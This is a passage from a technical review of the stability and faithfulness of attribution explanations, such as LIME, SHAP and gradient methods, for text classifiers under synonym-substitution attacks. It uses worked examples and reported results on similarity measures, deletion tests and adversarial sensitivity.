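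The altered texts kept less of their original meaning as the number of replacements grew. Four postgraduates rated the similarity in meaning on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high). For BERT on SST-2, the average ratings were about 2.7 after one replacement and between 2.1 and 2.2 after three. The ratings after three replacements are just above "medium", which hardly supports Yang and colleagues' claim that the altered texts keep the meaning unchanged. The results for one replacement are therefore the most useful.

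Sinha, Chen and colleagues had also attacked text explanations in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021). Burger, Walter and Le say in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024) that the design of those experiments may have made explanations look less stable than they are, citing the random variation in LIME's own explanations.

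### How the similarity measure changes the result

In the LIME results above, an attack that changes one word gives 80 per cent of the words a new rank. This is less serious than it sounds, because the rank correlation is still 0.80 and nearly four of the top five words are the same. As with rank agreement, one word moving to the top can change every rank.

When the measure guides the search, it also determines which edits the search keeps and when the search stops. The success rates given earlier for attacks on LIME explanations of tweets ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the measure and threshold. Burger and colleagues had already reported the same rates in 2024, so the 2024 and 2025 papers count as one experiment. The rates vary as widely for descriptions of medical symptoms, which are longer than the tweets. At a threshold of 50 per cent similarity, the attack succeeded on 98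 per cent of these descriptions with the Jaccard index but on 8 per cent with rank-biased overlap at p = 0.9.

A less sensitive measure also makes the search edit more of the text. At the same threshold, successful attacks on tweets changed 9 per cent of the words with the Kendall distance, 22 per cent with the Jaccard index and 25 per cent with rank-biased overlap at p = 0.9. More edits generally made the texts worse, so the choice of measure can cause both a low success rate and badly damaged texts. Burger and colleagues consider rank-biased overlap the best compromise, although the user has to choose p.

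The Jaccard index is so sensitive partly because it counts a synonym as a different word. If an attack replaces four of twelve distinct words, the two lists share eight words out of sixteen, and the index falls to 50 per cent, even if every synonym has the same score as the word it replaced. Changing 22 per cent of the words would by itself lower the index to about 64 per cent. The rest of the drop on tweets probably comes from words that entered or left LIME's list.

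Weighting each word by its original LIME score reduces the problem, because changes among low-scoring words then have little effect. On the symptom descriptions, at a 60 per cent threshold, the success rate fell from 100 per cent with the ordinary Jaccard index to 14 per cent with the weighted one.

### Giving credit for synonyms

A more direct remedy is to count a synonym as a partial match. The 2025 study by Burger and colleagues calls this synonymity weighting. For the Jaccard index, it pairs each original word with its replacement and adds up their similarities:

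weighted Jaccard = Σ Syn(a, replacement of a) / number of distinct words in both lists

Syn is 1 for an unchanged word and lies between 0 and 1 for a replaced one. Replacing "warm" with "tender" in the four-word text gives an ordinary Jaccard index of 3/5 = 0.6. If the two words have a similarity of 0.8, the weighted index is 3.8/5 = 0.76. A perfect synonym would raise it only to 0.8, because the denominator still counts both words. *Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025) describes an adjustment that counts each pair once, which would give 3.8/4 = 0.95.

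Burger and colleagues recalculated the similarities of the texts from their earlier attacks, using word embeddings to estimate how close the synonyms were. At the 50 per cent threshold, the success rates changed as follows:

| Similarity measure | Tweets, original | Tweets, weighted | Symptoms, original | Symptoms, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 88% | 0% | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 83% | 2% | 92% | 0% |
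| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 7% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Kendall distance | 100% | 86% | 100% | 96% |

They conclude that earlier findings of instability based on the Jaccard index or Spearman's footrule are suspect. This is fair, but the fall to almost zero exaggerates how robust LIME is. The original search stopped as soon as the unweighted similarity passed the threshold, so the altered texts only just succeeded. On tweets, weighting raised their average Jaccard similarity from 0.46 to 0.61, a modest increase that turned every success into a failure.

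The search also never tried to lower the weighted similarity, because the weights were applied afterwards. The reported effect of weighting therefore seems more likely to be overstated than understated. Burger argues the opposite, since weighting can only raise the similarity. But a search guided by the weighted measure, which Burger lists as future work, could choose different edits and continue past the old stopping point, so it would probably succeed more often. Until someone runs it, the weighted success rates are best read as lower limits.

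Burger also compared synonym scores from two kinds of word embeddings, GloVe and fastText, with scores from WordNet, which treats two words as either synonyms or not. Averaged over the four thresholds, the Jaccard success rate on tweets was 54 per cent without weighting, 1 per cent with GloVe, 2 per cent with fastText and 34 per cent with WordNet. The choice of source therefore makes a large difference for this measure, although Burger judges it to be fairly unimportant. Embeddings also give some similarity to unrelated words, such as "good" and "frog", so a bad replacement may still count as partly similar.

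### Looking for the fewest edits

An explanation that changes after one edit is more fragile than one that needs four edits to change as much. In an example from the 2024 study by Burger and colleagues, replacing "play" with "toy" in a tweet that mentions dogs, tennis and fetching balls lowered the similarity between the explanations to 28.9 per cent. Changing three more words lowered it only slightly further, to 26.5 per cent. The first edit alone raised LIME's score for "tennis" from 0.04 to 3.04 and moved the word from seventh place to first.

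A success rate would count both versions equally. Burger and colleagues found no similarity measure that consistently led the search to the smallest set of edits. They attribute this to the greedy search, which accepts an edit as soon as it lowers the similarity and so may use several weak edits where one strong edit would do. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) addresses this problem by searching for the fewest edits that reach a fixed similarity. The number of edits needed then measures robustness, and a higher number is better.

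Counting edits is easier to understand than k and doesn't involve dividing by a very small number. However, it treats replacing "press" with "hit" the same as replacing it with "newspaper", so the evaluator has to check the meaning of each edit separately.

### Why the optimised score needs a second measure

A search that tries hundreds of edits and keeps the most damaging ones does not show the effect of an ordinary edit. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the Spearman correlation for gradient × input was 0.48 with the full attack and 0.62 when the attack replaced words in random order but still selected the synonyms. Choosing the synonyms at random as well would probably have raised the correlation further. An evaluator who wants the typical effect should average over random edits made under the same rules, as Ivankay and colleagues did for comparison with TEF.

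The lowest similarity that a greedy search finds is also only an upper limit on the lowest possible similarity, because the search can miss edits that work only in combination. If an attack fails, a different search or set of candidate edits might still succeed.

The optimised score can also reflect peculiarities of the measure used in the search. In the four-word example, the L2 search selected "heartwarming" because it doubled one score. The distance of 2.0 looks large, but the cosine is still 0.958 and the words are in the same order. A second measure that the search didn't optimise shows whether the change goes beyond the property the search targeted.

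Ivankay and colleagues follow this practice with TEF. Their search optimises the Pearson correlation, and they also report two rank correlations and the overlap of the top 10, 30 and 50 per cent of words. All of these fell further than under the random attack, which makes the result more convincing. The second measure should differ enough from the first to be informative, as the overlap of top words does here.

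The classifiers in all these experiments are convolutional networks, recurrent networks, or transformers from the generation of BERT and RoBERTa. The 2025 papers by Burger and colleagues still use DistilBERT. A classifier built from a recent large language model needs to be tested with a new attack, because the tokenizer, the classifier and often the explanation method are different from those behind the existing success rates. Such an attack may take too long to run. Even with DistilBERT, Burger and colleagues had to leave out film reviews because the attacks would have taken about 125 days on one GPU.

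### Deletion tests on the altered text

Atmakuri, Ivankay, Yang, Burger and their colleagues report no descriptive accuracy for the altered texts. Yang and Burger remove words and record the change in the prediction, but they do so to decide which words to edit first, not to evaluate the resulting explanations. These studies therefore show how much the explanations changed but not whether the new explanations were accurate for the altered texts.

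Adding such a test would take little extra work, since the search already produces both the altered text and its explanation. For example, the cosine search above ended with "mild hilarious moving film", which has a positive probability of 0.943. The new explanation ranks "hilarious" first, and deleting that word lowers the probability to 0.450. The original explanation ranked "warm" first, and "mild" has taken its place in the new text. Deleting "mild" lowers the probability only to 0.924. By the attack's criterion, the new explanation is a failure of robustness because its cosine with the original is 0.687, yet it correctly identifies the word that matters most in the altered text.

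## What a changed or unchanged explanation proves

In explanation attacks, a large change in the attribution vector counts as a failure if the predicted label stays the same. But the classifier may have relied on different words in the altered text, in which case an accurate explanation has to change. A similarity score can't distinguish such a change from an error in the explanation method.

### A synonym with a different weight

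Suppose we replace "warm" with "toasty" in "warm funny moving film". The words are close in meaning, but the bag-of-words model gives "toasty" a weight of only 0.2. The logit falls from 3.0 to 1.2 and the probability from 0.953 to 0.769, so the label is still positive. The exact attribution vector is now (0.2, 1.5, 0.5, 0.0), and its cosine similarity to the old one is 0.714.

Compare an explainer that returns the exact vector with one that repeats the old vector and with the constant explainer, which always ranks the last word highest:

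| Explainer | Vector for the edited text | Cosine with its earlier vector | Top word | DA₁ (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | (0.2, 1.5, 0.5, 0.0) | 0.714 | funny | 0.426 |
| Repeats the old vector | (2.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.0) | 1.000 | toasty | 0.731 |
| Constant | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1.000 | film | 0.769 |

The exact explainer looks the least stable, but it is the only one that identifies "funny" as the word the prediction now depends on most. Removing "funny" lowers the probability from 0.769 to 0.426 and changes the label. Removing "toasty" lowers it only to 0.731, and removing "film" has no effect. An evaluator who saw only the cosines would prefer either of the other two explainers, although both are wrong about the new text.

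*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) and *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) both point out a weakness of stability measures. Explanations are naturally somewhat sensitive because the model itself is sensitive, so reducing their sensitivity may make them less accurate.

Stability and faithfulness can therefore occur in any combination:

| | Faithful to the model on both texts | Unfaithful on at least one text |
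|---|---|---|
| **Explanation hardly changes** | The exact vector when "movie" replaces "film" | The old vector repeated after "toasty" replaces "warm" |
| **Explanation changes a lot** | The exact vector when "toasty" replaces "warm" | Random scores, drawn afresh for each text |

An evaluator can identify an explanation's row from a similarity score, but needs information about the model to identify its column. Shanklin and colleagues include this requirement in their general definition of a faithfulness criterion, which must use the model's score on the original text, an altered text, or both. All eight published criteria that they express in this form meet the requirement.

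### The assumption behind stability tests

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, inferring unfaithfulness from instability relies on what they call the prediction assumption: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. If this is true, an explanation method that gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs must be unfaithful.

Whether "toasty" contradicts this assumption depends on what counts as a similar decision, since the label is the same but the probability has fallen by 0.184. The contradiction is clearer if "hilarious", with a weight of 3.0, also replaces "funny". The probability then returns to 0.937, close to the original 0.953, but the exact vector is now (0.2, 3.0, 0.5, 0.0), and its cosine with the original vector is only 0.663. "Hilarious" now provides most of the evidence that "warm" used to provide.

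In an additive model, replacing a single word can't change the explanation without changing the logit, because the logit changes by the same amount as the word's attribution. Replacing two words can, because their effects on the logit can cancel out. In a neural classifier, even one replacement could do it, because the new word can change the effect of its neighbours.

Ju and colleagues call it a logic trap to infer that an explanation is unreliable because it changes after a small edit that leaves the label the same. They argue that an unchanged label is weak evidence that the model's reasoning is unchanged, since a classifier with two classes would give the same label half the time even if its reasoning were completely random. Classifiers also change their predictions after edits that people barely notice, and such edits probably sometimes change the model's reasoning without changing the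 label.

The inference can also contradict a deletion test. When Yin and colleagues explained BERT's predictions on Yelp reviews, LIME had the highest comprehensiveness of the methods they tested (0.511), but its rank correlation after synonym edits was only 0.002. The gradient norm had a comprehensiveness of 0.273 and a rank correlation of 0.798. Under the prediction assumption, LIME is the less faithful of the two, but the deletion test suggests the opposite. LIME's random sampling probably explains part of its instability. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that further analysis is needed to determine whether the model or the explanation method causes low stability.

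### A classifier that has to select its evidence

Ju and colleagues wanted to show that a model's reasoning can change while its label stays the same. They needed to observe the reasoning without an attribution method, because the reliability of those methods was in dispute, so they built a classifier with two parts. A selector reads the whole text and picks some of the words, and a second network predicts the label from those words alone. If the selected words change, the second network must be using different evidence.

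On SST-2, the selector kept 20 per cent of the words, and the classifier was 85.6 per cent accurate. Keeping more words didn't improve accuracy. Ju and colleagues then replaced 10 or 20 per cent of the words in each sentence with synonyms, searching for edits that kept the label and made the new selection as different as possible from the old one. They counted each synonym as the word it replaced, so the substitutions alone did not reduce the overlap between the two selections.

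They measured overlap with an F1 score, which is 1 for identical selections and 0 for selections with no words in common:

| Words edited | Average overlap (F1) | Sentences with no selected word in common |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 31.8% |
| 20% | 0.18 | 50.5% |

When the selector keeps 20 per cent of the words, the overlap is about what chance would produce, because two random selections of that size have an expected F1 of 0.2. In a ten-word sentence, the selector keeps two words, and two random pairs have no word in common 62 per cent of the time.

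On MNLI, the selector kept 40 per cent of the words, and the overlap was between 0.37 and 0.52, again close to chance. However, these overlaps are the worst cases a search could find. Ju and colleagues do not report the overlap after replacing words with randomly chosen synonyms, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary edit changes the evidence.

### Is the selector itself unreliable?

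The selector might be unstable for reasons unrelated to how ordinary classifiers work. If so, the experiment would replace one unstable explainer with another.

The objection does not apply to this classifier because the selector is part of the model, whereas an attribution method describes a model from outside and can be wrong about it. If the selector picks "funny" in one sentence and "moving" in the other, the second network receives those words, so an unstable selector makes the classifier's reasoning unstable.

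The implications for a classifier that reads every word are less clear. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "masterpiece", and the selector can pick only one. A slight edit elsewhere in the review could make it switch to the other, so the overlap would fall from 1 to 0. An ordinary classifier would read both words before and after the edit, and its reliance on each might hardly change. Forcing a model to choose between words can therefore exaggerate how much an ordinary classifier's reasoning changes.

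The selector also reads the whole text before choosing. It might predict the label from all the words and then pass on any few words that lead the second network to the same label. The main reasoning would then happen in the selector and could stay similar even when the selections had nothing in common. Ju and colleagues treat similar selections as necessary but not sufficient for similar reasoning, but if the selector can work this way, similar selections may not be necessary.

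The experiment is therefore good evidence that a text classifier can change the evidence it uses while keeping the same label. One such classifier is enough to show that an unstable explanation isn't necessarily unfaithful. But the 31.8 and 50.5 per cent are not estimates of how many successful attacks on LIME or Integrated Gradients change the explanation because the classifier's evidence changed. That share is unknown and probably varies between methods.

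### The case for valuing stability anyway

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, consider robustness desirable in itself. They argue that an explanation is valid around an input only if it stays roughly constant for nearby inputs, and that people can use a robust explanation as an approximate substitute for the model in that region. Their robustness measure is the same kind of ratio as the robustness constant that Ivankay and colleagues later applied to text.

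One of their examples is a picture of a bull mastiff and a nearly identical copy. The classifier gave the correct breed a probability of 0.7308 for one and 0.7307 for the other, but the gradient explanations were very different. Such a small change in output makes it more plausible that the explanation method is at fault, though the "toasty hilarious" example shows that matching outputs do not prove it.

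Their comparison of two simple classifiers has the same ambiguity. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear model, but their explanations for a neural network varied considerably between neighbouring inputs. The methods may work less well on complex models, or the network may behave differently at those inputs. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conclude that most current methods are not robust even when the model is. Showing that the methods are at fault requires evidence that the model's reasoning is robust as well as its predictions.

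Their argument about validity also applies less directly to text than to numbers. If an explanation gives income a high score, we can reasonably expect it to hold for someone who earns slightly more, because income is still a feature of the new input. But when "toasty" replaces "warm", the new input no longer contains "warm". A score of 2.0 for "warm" doesn't describe the effect of "toasty", so it was never valid for the neighbouring text.

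Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether explanations should be robust when the model is not, and think there is probably no absolute answer. They consider it reasonable for explanations used in debugging to include unstable influences, such as an image classifier's reliance on background noise. When the goal is to understand the phenomenon the model predicts, they want explanations to focus on stable influences, and perhaps to be even more robust than the model.

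An explanation that is more robust than the model has to leave out some of what the model did. *ExSum* (2022) states that robustness "generally conflicts with correctness" and illustrates this with a decision tree that splits first on the second feature. Two inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 for that feature go down different branches, where the tree is likely to use entirely different features. A correct explainer should report this difference. *ExSum* also acknowledges that such erratic models are harder to understand, because it is harder to find patterns that apply to other inputs.

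Another argument for stability is that people expect similar cases to have similar important factors, according to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022). Someone who applies one explanation to a similar case will be misled if that case's explanation differs, whether the method or the model caused the difference. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* adds that users may lose trust in an explainer if they don't understand why its explanations differ.

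Explanations that change between similar texts do harm users, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the explanation method is unstable, taking more samples or switching to another method may help. If the model is erratic, a smoother explanation would hide the problem and mislead users about the model. It is better to fix the model, or at least to warn users that its explanations do not carry over to similar texts.

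Stability can also add information to an explanation that is already correct. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it. They prove that the gradient at a single point is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function. It becomes informative when the developer attests that the same gradient holds throughout a region around the point.

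This is a good reason to want stability, but it doesn't make an unverified similarity score more trustworthy. The proof is about the model's true gradient, so faithfulness is already assumed, and the stability is a property of the model. An explainer that repeats an old vector doesn't guarantee this stability. The theory is also about tabular data, where inputs can vary by arbitrarily small amounts, whereas the smallest edit to a text changes at least one character. And people can make explanations look similar on purpose. Günther and colleagues note that malicious providers can manipulate many explanation methods.

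### Expecting the explanation to change

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, reverse the stability test by looking for small edits that change the predicted label. They argue that the model's reasoning must then have changed, so a faithful explanation should change too. They call the average distance between the explanations before and after the edit adversarial sensitivity, and higher values are better. They present it as a necessary test of faithfulness, which can expose an unfaithful method but cannot prove that a method is faithful.

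They use the distance formula of Ivankay and colleagues, but replace the Pearson correlation with a version of Kendall's rank correlation that can handle texts with different numbers of tokens. The distance is 0 for identical rankings, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for reversed ones. Manna and Sett used synonym substitutions, character edits such as misspellings, and changes to details such as names, places and numbers. They kept an edited text only if the model gave the new label a probability of at least 70 per cent. These are their results for BERT on SST-2:

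| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sensitivity, synonyms | Sensitivity, character edits | Sensitivity, names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Integrated Gradients × input | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Gradient × input | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

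LIME and SHAP score well on both adversarial sensitivity and comprehensiveness. Gradient × input has high sensitivity but low comprehensiveness, while the plain gradient has the lowest sensitivity and middling comprehensiveness. Manna and Sett see these conflicts as a reason to use adversarial sensitivity alongside deletion tests, which they criticise for producing unnatural texts.

However, the scores may depend heavily on which class each explanation refers to. For example, "warm funny slow film" has the exact vector (2.0, 1.5, −1.8, 0.0) and a positive probability of 0.668. If "tedious", with a weight of −3.4, replaces "slow", the model predicts negative with a probability of 0.711, which passes the 70 per cent filter. If both explanations refer to the positive class, the ranking of the words is the same and the distance is 0. If each refers to the class predicted for its own text, every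 sign in the second explanation reverses and the distance is 1. An exact explainer can therefore get the best or worst possible score depending only on this convention.

Unrelated rankings would give a distance of 0.5, but LIME's distance of 0.86 corresponds to a correlation of −0.72, so its rankings were largely reversed. The reversal was strongest for changes to names and numbers, which alter little of the text. This suggests that the model weighed most words as before and the explanations switched to explaining the new label. The plain gradient changed least on the same edits, possibly because gradient scores are often unsigned, and a change of class can't reverse unsigned scores. Few of the name and number edits changed the label, so these averages are uncertain.

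Adversarial sensitivity still has an advantage over an ordinary stability test, because a constant explainer scores 0. But an explainer that draws new random scores for each text averages 0.5, about the same as Integrated Gradients in the table and well above the plain gradient. The scores would be easier to interpret if the test explained the same class before and after the edit and included a random explainer for comparison.

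### Separating changes in the model from errors in the explanation

Several controls help identify why an explanation did or did not change. The simplest is to match the model's probabilities as well as its labels, as Yin and colleagues did in their stability test. Limiting the change in probability to 0.05 would exclude "toasty", which lowers the probability by 0.184, but allow "toasty hilarious", which lowers it by only 0.016. Matching probabilities therefore excludes some real changes in the model's reasoning, but not those whose effects on the output cancel out.

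Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that explanations should vary where the model's behaviour varies. Instead of discarding edits, they divide the relative change in the explanation by the change in the model, measured either in its logits or in its internal representations. In the example, "toasty" changes the score of the first word by 90 per cent and the logit by 1.8, a ratio of 0.5. "Toasty hilarious" changes two scores by 90 and 100 per cent, for a combined L2 change of 1.35, but changes the logit by only 0.3. The ratio rises to 4.5, so the exact explainer appears nine times less stable. (Both figures leave out "film", whose score of zero cannot be used as a divisor.)

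Using the model's internal representations addresses this problem more directly. Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which altered inputs keep their label even though their representations have moved close to those of the other class. A large difference between two representations suggests that the model's reasoning may have changed, but it doesn't identify which words are responsible. Agarwal and colleagues experimented on tabular data, so the approach still needs testing on text. An explainer that always gives the same explanation gets a perfect score on every version of the measure, because the change in its explanation is zero, whatever that change is divided by.

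Deletion tests on both texts can catch the constant explainer. It helps to apply each ranking to each text, matching "toasty" with "warm":

| Words removed | Probability, original text | Probability, edited text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.953 | 0.769 |
| Top word of the original explanation ("warm" or "toasty") | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Top word of the new explanation ("funny") | 0.818 | 0.426 |

Each explanation does better on its own text, which is good evidence that the explanation changed because the model's behavior did. If the old ranking had done better than the new one on the edited text, the explainer would probably have made an error. If both had done equally well, several words might carry the same evidence, and the change in ranking would matter less. The evaluator should use the same removal operator on both texts and ideally repeat the comparison with a different operator.

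A stronger control uses a model whose reasoning is known, such as a bag-of-words model or a small decision tree. The evaluator can then compare each explanation with the correct one instead of with the other explanations. The repeated vector has an L2 distance of 0 from the exact vector on the original text but 1.8 on the edited text, which shows an error that the cosine of 1 between the two explanations did not. However, a method that passes on a simple model may still fail on a transformer, where words interact.

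Ju and colleagues suggest two more controls. One is to exclude predictions with low confidence, because the model's reasoning becomes more random as its uncertainty increases. This is easy to do, but "toasty", with a probability of 0.769, would pass a 70 per cent threshold. Neural classifiers can also be confident for bad reasons, so Ju and colleagues recommend calibrating the confidence scores. The other control is to make the classifier more robust, for example by training it on adversarial examples, so that similar texts are more likely to involve similar reasoning. Any remaining instability is then more likely to come from the explanation method. But this training creates a different classifier, so an evaluator interested in explanations of the original still has to test those.
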